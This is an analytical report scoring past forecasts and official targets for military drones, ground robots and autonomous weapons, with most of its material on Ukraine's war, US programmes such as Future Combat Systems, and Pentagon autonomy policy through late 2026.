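Some claims about the robots' share of supply work go further than the evidence. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) puts the share at roughly 80 percent of front-line logistics. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a robot strike unit called NC13, gave a similar figure of up to 80 percent, plus 90 percent of evacuations, but only for one corps's offensive in the autumn of 2026. Such a high share is more plausible for a well-equipped corps than for the whole front.

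Small Wars Journal prices a ground robot at $10,000 to $30,000, so the US Army could have bought 100 to 300 of them for the price of one Robotic Combat Vehicle. The robot the journal describes carried a heavy machine gun and held a contested road junction for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Aerial drones watched for approaching Russians, and a remote operator fired the gun.

Ukraine's ground robots were still crude in 2025. *The Ukrainian military is set to receive 15,000 combat robots this year* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025) reports ratings from three unit commanders and another specialist, who scored the robots out of ten for each job. The robots scored 5.5 for supply runs and explosive attacks, and 3 for evacuation and machine-gun fire. In one test, a mine-clearing robot set off two of 15 mines. Units sent robots to evacuate the wounded only when a human team would almost certainly have died.

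Russia also uses ground robots in the thousands, though Ukrainian institutions disagree about how many Ukraine has hit. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) gives the total for the year up to mid-September and says that Ukrainian units destroyed or knocked out more than 500 in August alone. By late November, the claim for 2026 had passed 4,000. However, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that the General Staff's tally for the entire war was 3,213. The General Staff may count only confirmed kills, or units may be reporting the same wreck twice.

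### The attack at Lyptsi and its successors

In December 2024, the Khartiia brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without sending in infantry. Two of its soldiers described the attack in *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault*, published by the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media.

Five to seven people began the planning. They worked out each robot's route from detailed aerial images, which they had to update almost daily because one rainstorm could make a usable track impassable. The brigade then rehearsed on a training ground to find out how fast its robots could cross different kinds of terrain.

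It used several dozen machines in the attack, including reconnaissance drones, heavy bombers, explosive drones and ground vehicles. A robot with a machine gun drove to its position and opened fire. According to Ukrainska Pravda, it was partly meant to draw Russian fire and reveal the Russians' positions, a job infantry would normally have done. A ground robot packed with explosives then reached its target in a dense wood. The blast wrecked the fortifications and stripped away the trees, so the aerial drones could see the whole position.

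The Russians responded with mortars and small arms. One ground robot got stuck, and the machine-gun robot bogged down on its way back. The brigade secured a foothold in a follow-up assault.

A sergeant said that Russian fire had not destroyed a single drone. 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* reports that The Wall Street Journal watched the brigade's footage and saw a harder fight, in which Russian FPV drones dived at the ground vehicles. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, also reported the attack, but Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s Army performs its first ever attack employing robotic systems only* shows that the institute relied on the brigade's spokesman. The attack certainly took place, but accounts of how well it went rest mostly on the brigade's own judgement.

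In the summer of 2025, a unit of the 3rd Assault Brigade used robots to capture a Russian position, whereas the robots at Lyptsi had destroyed one. The unit's FPV drones and explosive ground robots hit fortifications that had withstood two earlier assaults. As another robot approached a ruined dugout, the Russians inside held up a cardboard sign to say they wanted to surrender. Aerial drones guided the two survivors to Ukrainian lines, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*.

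A much bigger attempt in the autumn of 2026 failed. Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines near Lyman: 18 with anti-tank launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight filled with explosives. These details come from 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), whose title calls this the first all-robot assault in history, although Lyptsi came nearly two years earlier. Russian sources said FPV drones and air-dropped bombs stopped the robots. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that the Russian drones won but argues that the defeat hardly matters because Ukraine is building tens of thousands more robots.

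Operations described as "robot-only" expose only robots to danger, but people still plan and run them. After robots cleared a Russian position near Kupiansk in 2026, the unit stressed that the operation had involved dozens of planners, operators, engineers and mechanics (Khomenko (2026), in *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots, Video*).

### Ukraine's own targets

Ukrainian leaders set numerical targets too, and these can be scored like the American ones.

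| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 million drones built in 2024 | About 2.2 million |
| 10,000 ground robots delivered in 2024 | Apparently missed by half or more |
| 15,000 ground robots delivered in 2025 | Almost 15,000, or perhaps fewer |
| 25,000 ground robots contracted in the first half of 2026 | Just over 22,000 by early July |
| At least 50,000 ground robots contracted in 2026 | Not yet due |
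| Over 7 million drones built in 2026 | Not yet due |

President Volodymyr Zelensky set the first target in December 2023, and industry more than doubled it. Ukraine badly missed its 2024 target for ground robots. Shmyhal later said that deliveries tripled in 2025, which would put the 2024 figure at about 5,000, but even that looks high. Ukrainska Pravda found that the state had supplied almost no robots in 2024, and that the ministry's contracts in the second half of the year were worth about $2.4 million. At $10,000 to $30,000 each, that would have bought between 80 and 240 robots. Volunteers and the brigades themselves may have supplied some of the rest.

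The 2025 result depends on which official statement one uses. Shmyhal reported almost 15,000 deliveries, and UNN's *The Ministry of Defense fully fulfilled the army's request* reports his claim that the ministry had exceeded the army's order. But the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026) describes the 22,000 as nearly double the previous year's total, which implies that only a little over 11,000 were contracted in 2025. Deliveries ordered by other buyers could explain the gap, but if not, Ukraine fell about a quarter short of its target.

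In April 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced a target of contracting 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year, which was already more than half over (Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026)). The ministry contracted at least 22,000, or 88 percent of the target, but only "thousands" of those had arrived by July.

These misses are small compared with those on Congress's goals for 2010 and 2015, and Ukraine made up even the worst one within about a year. The targets were set only six to twelve months ahead, like Robert Gates's target for drone patrols, and mostly concerned machines that soldiers were already using. Enthusiasts in the brigades took up the machines before the ministry set targets for them, whereas Warner had tried to start with the targets.

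Some of the newer goals are harder to judge. Fedorov also wanted robots to do 100 percent of front-line logistics, but gave no date. In September, by then out of office, he promised a humanoid robot in combat within six months and a Russian position taken without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). Zelensky had already announced in April that Ukraine had taken a position without infantry, so Fedorov either meant something more ambitious or set a target that Ukraine had met in 2025. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, has said that units using ground robots could need up to 30 percent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026 (Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*). That date is weeks away, but the forecast is almost impossible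 to prove wrong because it says "could" and "up to".

### Who expected small drones to matter

The evidence was available before 2022. Soldiers in eastern Ukraine began using small drones for reconnaissance in 2014 and were dropping explosives from them by 2015.

Most specialists were thinking about larger aircraft. In a 2016 article in the journal International Security, the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded that drones were unlikely to have a large impact on wars between states. They limited the claim to the drones of their day, and their reasoning fits the Predator and Reaper, as the loss of Reapers to the Houthis has since shown. But a defence ministry that used the article to plan for a major war would have overlooked small drones, the weapon that mattered most in Ukraine.

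T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, was much more accurate. In a 2014 essay for War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, he argued that small, smart and numerous weapons would beat a few expensive ones. He was right that the weapons would be small and numerous, but making them smart has taken longer, and Ukraine fielded millions of drones by relying on a human pilot to fly each one.

Drones met institutional resistance in Ukraine too, even with Russian troops on its territory. OSW says that Syrskyi still underestimated drones in 2024 and blocked an initiative by Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then the head of Ukraine's drone forces.

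### How much the machines decide

Humans remotely control nearly all drone and ground robot activity in Ukraine. RAND found that ground robots are mostly remotely operated and that their autonomous functions tend to cover single tasks, such as marking enemy positions that the software has recognized. Ground robots still cannot drive across a battlefield without help.

Some aerial drones are semi-autonomous weapons, such as the self-guiding version of the Shrike. Once the pilot has selected a target, image-recognition software holds the drone on course for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often worst. In October 2025 OSW judged that the technology needed more work before wide use. The cameras' video was often too poor for the software, which also could not reliably steer the drone into a tank's weak spot. Nobody has published a trustworthy count of how many strikes use this software.

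Drones that chose their own targets had reached only initial tests, in which they looked for vehicles and attacked them. A human at a command post still decided on real strikes. OSW thought it was "only a matter of time" before Ukraine handed that decision to drones too, but did not say when it expected this to happen.

24 Канал describes a tactic in which large drones drop ground robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, and the robots then travel "autonomously" to their targets. If this is accurate, the robots drive themselves, but people choose the destinations. The same article says that soldiers remotely controlled the 28 robots at Lyman and that jamming is the main obstacle to larger attacks.

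### Why numbers grew faster than delegation

Jamming should have pushed both armies towards autonomous drones, since these can fly without a radio link. By some estimates, jamming stopped up to 75 percent of all drones in 2024. In 2023 Ukraine tried drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, but it dropped them and bet on AI guidance instead.

Fibre-optic cable turned out to be the best available answer to jamming, the problem that autonomy was supposed to solve. Russia used fibre-optic drones in large numbers from early 2025, and OSW considers them one of the key advantages that helped it drive Ukrainian forces out of the Kursk region. Within months Ukraine was rushing to build its own. The cable cannot be jammed, carries a sharp picture, and leaves every decision to the pilot. OSW calls this a technological regression, because anti-tank missiles of the mid-20th century already trailed a control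 line.

Cost is another obstacle to letting robots drive themselves. A self-driving robot needs better sensors and a powerful computer, which RAND notes would make it considerably more expensive. If the computer is somewhere else, the robot again depends on a vulnerable communications link. Expensive electronics make little sense on a machine that will probably last only a few trips.

The shortage of soldiers, however, is a reason to automate further. An officer told Ukrainska Pravda that one armed ground robot needs at least four people, including the crew of the aerial drone that relays its signal. Better software could free some of them. But remote control already reduces the number of infantry needed at the front, where Ukraine is shortest of them. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen drone operators can hold several kilometres of front that once took dozens of soldiers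 in trenches, though that comparison probably leaves out the mechanics and drivers who support the operators.

The number of ground robots could grow quickly because Ukrainian units tolerate failure. The US Army lost confidence in SWORDS after its turret moved without a command, but Ukrainian soldiers have kept using robots even after some stalled, sank in mud or failed to explode at the door of a dugout, because the alternative was to send a person. The Khartiia sergeant said, "Lose one, build another." Brigades repair and modify the machines in their own workshops, and Tencore's director stopped counting changes to its main model after the 300th.

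### Whether other armies will follow

American forces have begun to buy cheap drones and ground robots partly because of the war in Ukraine, but some analysts doubt that the pattern there will hold elsewhere. OSW attributes part of the drones' success to an unusual battlefield. Minefields and fortifications along a 1,200-kilometre front prevent rapid movement and force Russian troops to advance in small groups, which drones are good at hunting. Artillery and guided missiles still do much to prevent a breakthrough, and OSW thinks drones will probably never fully replace them.

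Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, argued in August 2025 that NATO should not replace traditional firepower with drones. Ukraine relies on drones partly because it lacks shells, aircraft and soldiers. NATO's strength is in the air, and Russia has had more practice than anyone at stopping small drones.

A company that makes ground robots raises a similar objection about them. Ukr Armo Tech, which also builds armoured vehicles, says that robots complement armour but don't replace it, and Ukraine has an 80 percent shortage of armoured vehicles for evacuating the wounded (Mukhina (2026), in *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*). The company has a commercial interest in this view because it makes both.

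Bronk makes a strong point about shortages, but it doesn't explain why Russia, which had more artillery, aircraft and men than Ukraine, also turned to small drones on a huge scale. That suggests the drones are worth having even for an army with other options, at least on a static front. Neither side has shown how well drones would work in a war of rapid movement or across an ocean. An American or European army would also have to do without the Chinese motors, batteries and fibre-optic cable that Ukraine's drone production depends on.

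## Past forecasts that machines would take over combat decisions

Pilots steer Ukraine's FPV drones into their targets, a job that some forecasters expected machines to take over. Because these forecasts were about authority, they bear more directly than any count of robots on what militaries will let AI decide. They are also harder to score, because none of those described here gives the share of decisions that machines would make by a certain year. Most also combine several claims, some of which could prove right and others wrong: that a machine could make a combat decision, that someone would permit it to, and that forces would actually use it that way.

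### Strategic Computing, 1983

In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed spending about $600 million over five years on what it called machine intelligence. Its *Strategic Computing* (1983) said the United States might one day launch "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on long reconnaissance and attack missions. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* quotes this passage, but DARPA's first projects left far more to people than the article's title suggests.

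DARPA began by arguing that existing computers were inflexible. In a recent war, a radar that was supposed to track any aircraft had failed when four flew in together and then split up in four directions. It aimed at the midpoint between them until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but programmers had to write it at home and fly it to the front, which took several days. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt to such surprises on the spot.

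The first project was a land vehicle meant to cross up to 50 kilometres of open country by itself, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It would navigate with an expert system, a program made of if-then rules taken from human specialists. DARPA estimated that the program would have to apply 7,000 rules a second, while existing expert systems applied 50 to 100. The vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times what the most powerful conventional computers of 1983 could do.

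The other two projects were meant to advise people. The Pilot's Associate would handle routine cockpit tasks and act alone only when the pilot had arranged it beforehand, for example by adjusting the controls if a wing was damaged. The battle-management system would estimate an enemy fleet's likely intentions, simulate possible responses and rank them. The commander would choose one, and the system would write and send the orders.

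In 1983 DARPA made bold forecasts of what machines could do, but it was fairly cautious about which decisions people would let them make. It reported that commanders worried about autonomous systems during the transition from peace to war, when the rules for opening fire may change quickly. The one exception was defence against nuclear missiles, where DARPA thought the country would have so little time that it would probably have to rely almost completely on automation.

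According to Time, the $900,000 prototype vehicle mistook shadows for logs, wobbled as it approached gates and got mixed up at intersections. In a 1987 trial it crossed about 600 metres of rough ground at 3 kilometres an hour, roughly an eightieth of the planned distance at a twentieth of the planned speed. Faster computers alone did not solve the problem. By 2003 a good desktop processor could execute nearly 10 billion instructions a second, the low end of DARPA's range, yet the Army's test vehicles for Future Combat Systems still needed frequent help.

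Some of the software goals were more realistic. One was to understand speech in an office with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Commercial dictation programs could transcribe that many words by the late 1990s, though transcribing speech is easier than understanding it. The Navy's Pacific Fleet headquarters also tried an expert system from the battle-management project, which helped its staff decide which ships to reassign.

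DARPA therefore predicted well what commanders would permit, since they accepted software as an adviser and kept the decisions themselves. It was much too optimistic about the feasibility of machines that had to navigate by sight. DARPA never had an autonomous attack vehicle to offer, so the question of whether an army would use one did not arise.

### Adams and the argument from speed, 2001

Thomas Adams, a retired US Army officer, predicted in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001) that coming military systems would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for humans to direct, and that they would make the battlefield too complex as well. He also expected sensor networks to produce more data than a person could absorb in time to intervene. The US Army War College's journal republished the article in 2011.

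On this view, each side automates a little more to keep up with the other, and the human role shrinks to a formality without anyone having to decide to hand over authority. Adams doubted that laws or policies requiring human control would hold, because they would slow down the side that obeyed them.

Later writers took the idea further under the name "hyperwar". *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* describes it as war in which human decisions may be almost entirely absent from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Others were sceptical. Herr (2015) wrote in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* that "reports of man's obsolescence have been exaggerated", and pointed out that analysts in the 1960s had already expected human performance to matter much less.

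Adams was right about defence against missiles, where a crew may have only seconds to react. The guns that protect warships could already fire automatically when he wrote. In 2003, during the Iraq war, land-based American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after misidentifying both planes as missiles. Soldiers were at the controls, but a Defense Science Board review found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

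The review recommended giving operators more control, which is the opposite of what Adams's argument predicts. An army whose fast machine shoots down friendly aircraft has a strong reason to slow the machine down, even at some risk from real missiles.

His point about data has become more persuasive with time. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to list tens of thousands of suspected militants in Gaza. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked every target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, they formally made each decision but relied mostly on the software to judge who was a target.

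Adams has so far been wrong about attacks by drones and ground vehicles. Millions of small machines arrived in Ukraine, but people steer them one at a time. His central claim also has no date, so it can never be clearly refuted.

### The Air Force's flight plan, 2009

In May 2009, the US Air Force finished its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*. It expected humans to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions rather than making them. Advances in AI would let aircraft "make combat decisions and act within legal and policy constraints" without necessarily needing human input. The Air Force also expected that by 2047 technology would cut the time needed to observe, decide and act to millionths or billionths of a second.

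The planners distinguished more carefully than Adams had between what machines could do and what they would be allowed to do. They wrote that machines could be allowed to make lethal decisions only after political and military leaders settled the legal and ethical questions, including who is responsible for mistakes. They wanted leaders to debate these questions soon so that policy would guide the engineering rather than follow it.

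The Pentagon issued a policy three years later, so that part of the plan went roughly as intended. The rest is not due for another 21 years. One early sign in the plan's favour is that the Air Force has now ordered Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are much like the "loyal wingman" it described, an unmanned aircraft that would accompany a crewed one on attacks. But a pilot will still direct these aircraft, so they are better evidence that machines will take over flying than that they will take over decisions to kill.

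The forecast's wording also makes it hard to disprove. If Air Force drones aren't choosing their own targets in 2047, the planners can say that leaders never resolved the legal questions.

### The open letter of 2015

AI researchers made the most quoted forecast at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. In an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, they said that deploying autonomous weapons was "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades". Thousands of people eventually signed the letter, including many leading AI scientists.

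The signatories defined such weapons much as the Pentagon does. Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all targeting decisions.

The signatories reasoned mainly from cost. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons would need no rare materials, only hardware and software that were getting cheaper anyway. The signatories thought that if any major power pushed ahead, an arms race was "virtually inevitable", and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every serious army and eventually for terrorists and warlords.

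The deadline implied by "years, not decades" falls anywhere from about 2025 to 2035, depending on how strictly one reads the phrase. By a loose standard, the signatories were right about feasibility well before then. Weapons that find a narrow kind of target predate the letter. The Israeli Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects. Searching for particular people is much harder than homing in on a radar signal, and nobody has shown publicly that a cheap quadcopter can find them reliably in a war.

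The researchers' comparison to Kalashnikovs was right in one respect, since cheap armed quadcopters and similar small drones did spread to armies and armed groups around the world. But nearly all of these drones are remotely piloted, a type the letter excluded. The researchers correctly predicted that the hardware would be cheap, but they also expected autonomy to spread with it.

The letter was a warning as well as a forecast. Its signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", but ten years later governments had not agreed on one. If the campaign made some militaries more careful, it helped prevent what the signatories predicted, and they deserve less blame for the error. There is little evidence either way on whether the campaign had this effect.

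### Weapons that may have chosen their own targets

The best-known possible use of autonomous weapons in combat was in Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo there reported that, in fighting the previous year, forces of the Tripoli government had "hunted down" retreating troops with combat drones or with lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

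Many newspapers reported this as the first killing by an autonomous drone, which the panel had not claimed. The panel did not describe a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 picked the target, name any victims of such a strike, or explain how it knew what mode the drones were in. It listed the Kargu-2 with other weapons, so it is unclear which of them hit the convoys.

A drone that can work without a data link does not necessarily choose its own targets. It may lose its link and keep flying at a vehicle that a human has already picked, as some drones now do in Ukraine. The head of STM, the company that makes the Kargu-2, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had a reputation to defend, and the company had advertised the drone's ability to recognize targets by machine learning.

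The Pentagon's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers any weapon that "can" choose its own targets. A Kargu-2 with a working autonomous mode would qualify even if soldiers always steered it by hand. Autonomous weapons may therefore have been used in Libya without carrying out any autonomous attacks.

The Ukrainian company Saker made a more direct claim in October 2023, when it told New Scientist that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Nobody has independently confirmed the claim, and Saker had a commercial interest in making it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with OSW's finding, two years later, that such drones were still in early testing.

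The Patriot shootdowns remain far better documented than either case because the victims were allies and two governments investigated. Nobody is likely to examine the software after an attack on enemies. The wreckage looks the same whether the drone or its pilot chose the target, so some autonomous attacks are probably missing from the public record.

### What US policy allows in late 2026

The Pentagon does not ban autonomous weapons. It issued its directive on them in November 2012 and the current version in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 text does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. A new weapon must perform well in realistic tests, comply with the law of war and let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that neither version defines "appropriate".

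An autonomous weapon also needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, unless it falls under an exemption, such as the one for ships' defensive guns. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

Officials have often taken the directive to be stricter than it is. According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department treated the 2012 version as a de facto barrier to building autonomous systems. Breaking Defense later reported that, as of 2019, the Pentagon said no weapon had yet needed the senior review. That could mean that the technology wasn't ready, or that programme managers preferred designs that avoided the review. By 2023 outsiders could no longer tell whether anything had changed, because a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09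 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The department itself has added to the confusion by saying, in a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This is true of an autonomous weapon only if switching it on counts as being in the loop.

Pressure to loosen the policy grew during 2026. In January Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March the Pentagon took actions against the AI company Anthropic that *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) calls unprecedented and coercive. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

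On June 5, President Trump signed the memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. According to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, one of its aims was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how he would protect American troops and their allies if the revision cut testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force.

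The 90 days ended on September 3. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have issued a new version, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force in early December. The memo on the new Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't settle which decisions machines may make. The command's mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which concerns the supply of machines.

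Liang reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text that would write the review process into law. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets. It would also bar autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and set up a register of failures and near misses. If outsiders could read the register, future forecasts would be much easier to score.

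The same senators urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so their bill would both regulate and encourage delegation. They also made the Pentagon's test office responsible for checking the weapons, an office whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version is vaguer and defers more to the Pentagon. Wilbanks and Chappell think important gaps in the protection of civilians remain (*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, 2026).

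### How these forecasts compare with the numerical targets

| Forecast | Feasibility | Permission | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | Too optimistic about vehicles, better on advice and speech | Right that commanders would keep the choice | Some advisory software, no autonomous attack vehicles |
| Adams, 2001 | Right for missile defence, unproven for most attacks | Mostly wrong so far: formal human control has survived | Common in missile defence, rare or unconfirmed in attack |
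| Air Force flight plan, 2009 | Not due until 2047 | Policy arrived in 2012 and allows it after review | No publicly confirmed case by an Air Force drone |
| Open letter, 2015 | Right on a loose standard | The ban its signatories wanted had not arrived by 2025 | A few disputed cases, nothing like the Kalashnikov |

The open letter was largely right about feasibility and wrong about adoption. Strategic Computing failed on feasibility because its vehicle could not interpret the terrain ahead, and the Army's later robots failed for much the same reason. In missile defence, the technology worked and militaries adopted it, sometimes trusting it too much.

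Even for the letter, the conclusion depends on a loose definition of "feasible". A drone that can identify a tank on a clear day meets that definition, but a commander also needs to know how often it will mistake an ambulance for a tank. Some apparent reluctance to adopt a working technology may be a sensible judgement that it doesn't work well enough yet.

American policy has permitted autonomous weapons, with conditions, for 14 years, so it explains less of the gap between forecasts and practice than people often suppose. Russia and Ukraine were not bound by the Pentagon's directive and had strong reasons to use whatever worked, but they too kept people in charge of nearly every strike.

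The numerical targets had deadlines, so they could be checked. In 2015, it was clear that the US Army had no fleet of robot fighting vehicles. The delegation of combat decisions to machines is much easier to hide or misjudge, because a software change can move a decision from the operator to the machine while the drone, the crew and the official description stay the same.

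## How the forecasts scored and why they missed

Most forecasts that machines would take over combat decisions had no deadline, but many targets for numbers of robots did. Nineteen of the targets set since 2000 have come due, and militaries met four of them.

Each target in the table called for a certain number or share of unmanned machines, or a first delivery or use, by a date that has now passed. For targets still unmet, the slip is measured to December 2026.

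| Target | Set by | Due | Result | Slip | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | Congress, 2000 | 2010 | No qualifying aircraft | 16 years so far | Goal |
| One-third of new ground combat vehicles unmanned | Congress, 2000 | 2015 | None; programme cancelled | 11 years so far | Goal |
| Donkey-class robots in Future Combat Systems | Army task force, 2002 | 2009 | None | 17 years so far | Prediction |
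| First unmanned strike aircraft (UCAV) delivered | Pentagon, 2002 | 2007 | Cancelled | 19 years so far | Plan |
| First Future Combat Systems unit operating | Army, 2003 | End of 2010 | Cancelled | 16 years so far | Plan |
| 18 armed SWORDS robots in Iraq | Army, by January 2005 | Spring 2005 | Three, in June 2007 | Over 2 years for those three | Plan |
| Autonomous robots following infantry into battle | Popular Science, 2005 | 2015 | Not routine | 11 years so far | Prediction |
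| Unmanned aircraft starting to replace F-14s, F-15s and F-16s | Pentagon, 2005 | 2020–2025 | Crewed fighters kept the work | 1 year so far | Prediction |
| 4,000 ground robots | Army, 2006 | End of 2006 | Met | None | Plan |
| 50 round-the-clock drone patrols | Robert Gates, 2009 | Fiscal 2011 | Met | None | Plan |
| 30 percent of equipment robotic | Russia, 2010s | 2025 | Far short for vehicles | 1 year so far | Goal |
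| Mass production of ground combat robots begins | Sergei Shoigu, 2018 | 2018 | Met, roughly | None | Prediction |
| MQ-25 tanker operational | Navy, 2018 | 2024 | Still in testing | 2 years so far | Plan |
| "Multiple thousands" of Replicator drones | Kathleen Hicks, 2023 | August 2025 | Hundreds | Unknown | Plan |
| 1 million drones built | Volodymyr Zelensky, 2023 | End of 2024 | About 2.2 million | None | Plan |
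| 10,000 ground robots delivered | Ukraine, 2023–24 | End of 2024 | Half or fewer | Up to about a year | Plan |
| 15,000 ground robots delivered | Ukraine, 2025 | End of 2025 | "Almost", or a quarter short | Unclear | Plan |
| 30,000 Drone Dominance drones | Pentagon, 2025 | July 2026 | 13,440 by August 25 | At least several weeks | Plan |
| 25,000 ground robots contracted | Ukraine, 2026 | June 2026 | Just over 22,000 | Unclear | Plan |

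Four of the 19 targets were met, or 21 percent. Three of the targets were goals rather than predictions, and leaving them out raises the rate to four out of 16, or 25 percent. (The Russian figure is less clearly a goal than Congress's are. If it was a real plan, the rate is four out of 17.) A lenient scorer could also accept Ukraine's two near misses, the 15,000 and 25,000 ground robots, which would raise the rate to six out of 16, or 38 percent.

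The 30 percent allowance for late forecasts could stop at most five of the 15 from counting as misses, all five set since 2023, though it would also keep the Russian target open for another couple of years. The slips also need careful reading, because once a programme has ended, its slip measures only the time since its deadline.

The table omits statements too vague to score, such as the SWORDS maker's promise of "a huge revolution" within two months, the clearest dated sales claim in the record. It also omits targets that are not yet due, including the first Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) unit in fiscal 2028, which is almost certainly another miss.

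The met and missed targets differ most in how far ahead they were set. Militaries met four of the ten targets with deadlines of two and a half years or less, but none of the nine set at least five years ahead. Those nine represent only about six separate efforts, because three depended on Future Combat Systems and two on the unmanned strike aircraft.

### Which causes recur

The ratings below are judgements based on the public record of six efforts that disappointed their backers. For several of these efforts, officials never said which problem was decisive.

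| Cause | Future Combat Systems robots | Strike aircraft | SWORDS | Uran-9 | RCV | Pentagon small drones since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving off-road | Major | Does not apply | Hardly tested | Some | Major | Does not apply |
| Radio link | Major | Some | Not reported | Major | Major | Some |
| Cost | Major | Some | Minor | Not reported | Major | Some |
| Changing requirements | Major | Major | No | No | Some | No |
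| No committed user | Some | Major | Major | No | No | No |
| Shortage of parts | No | No | No | No | No | Major |

All three large ground vehicles had driving and radio problems, over two decades and in two countries. Each problem makes the other worse. A robot that can't judge the ground needs a person to watch its video, which requires a strong radio link, while a robot that keeps losing its link has to drive itself, which requires good software. An army that fixes only one of these problems still has a vehicle that gets stuck. Aircraft avoid the driving problem because there is little to hit at 5,000 metres, which probably explains much of why drones spread so much earlier than ground robots.

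Cost also comes up repeatedly, but the problem differed by program. Only Future Combat Systems had a huge overrun, and most of that came from crewed vehicles and the network. The RCV looked expensive mainly compared with Ukraine's robots, and the strike aircraft looked expensive mainly compared with crewed fighters that were already in the budget.

Wartime changes in requirements mainly affected Future Combat Systems. The Air Force also changed its requirements for the strike aircraft, but no war forced it to. War helped the adoption of robots at least as often as it hindered it. The roadside bombs that discredited the Army's thinly armoured vehicles also created demand for thousands of bomb-disposal robots.

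SWORDS and the strike aircraft most clearly lacked a committed user. Both had backers, but the people who would have had to operate or pay for them preferred something else. The Army stopped the RCV programme but said afterwards that it still wanted such a vehicle, so a willing customer isn't enough.

A goal set to push an institution belongs in a different category. John Warner wanted to startle the services, which explains why Congress chose such a high number but not why the Army had no working robots of the right kind in 2015. The shortage of legal parts applies to only one case.

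### What the successes share

The Army's 4,000 ground robots, Gates's patrols and Zelensky's million drones all involved machines that factories were already making and troops were already using in a war. Humans steered the machines, and commanders wanted more of them even though they expected to lose some.

Shoigu's forecast about ground combat robots differs from the others because Russia did start producing the Uran-9 roughly on time. But the vehicle had just failed its trial in Syria, so meeting the delivery target did not mean the robot was much use.

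Some of the failures also had these features, so the features don't guarantee success. SWORDS was a remotely controlled robot with a deadline a few months away, during a war. Ukraine's ground robots had every feature on the list by 2025, and the government still fell short of its numbers in 2025 and 2026. But it fell short by much less than the Pentagon usually did, so these features seem more likely to reduce a miss than to prevent one.

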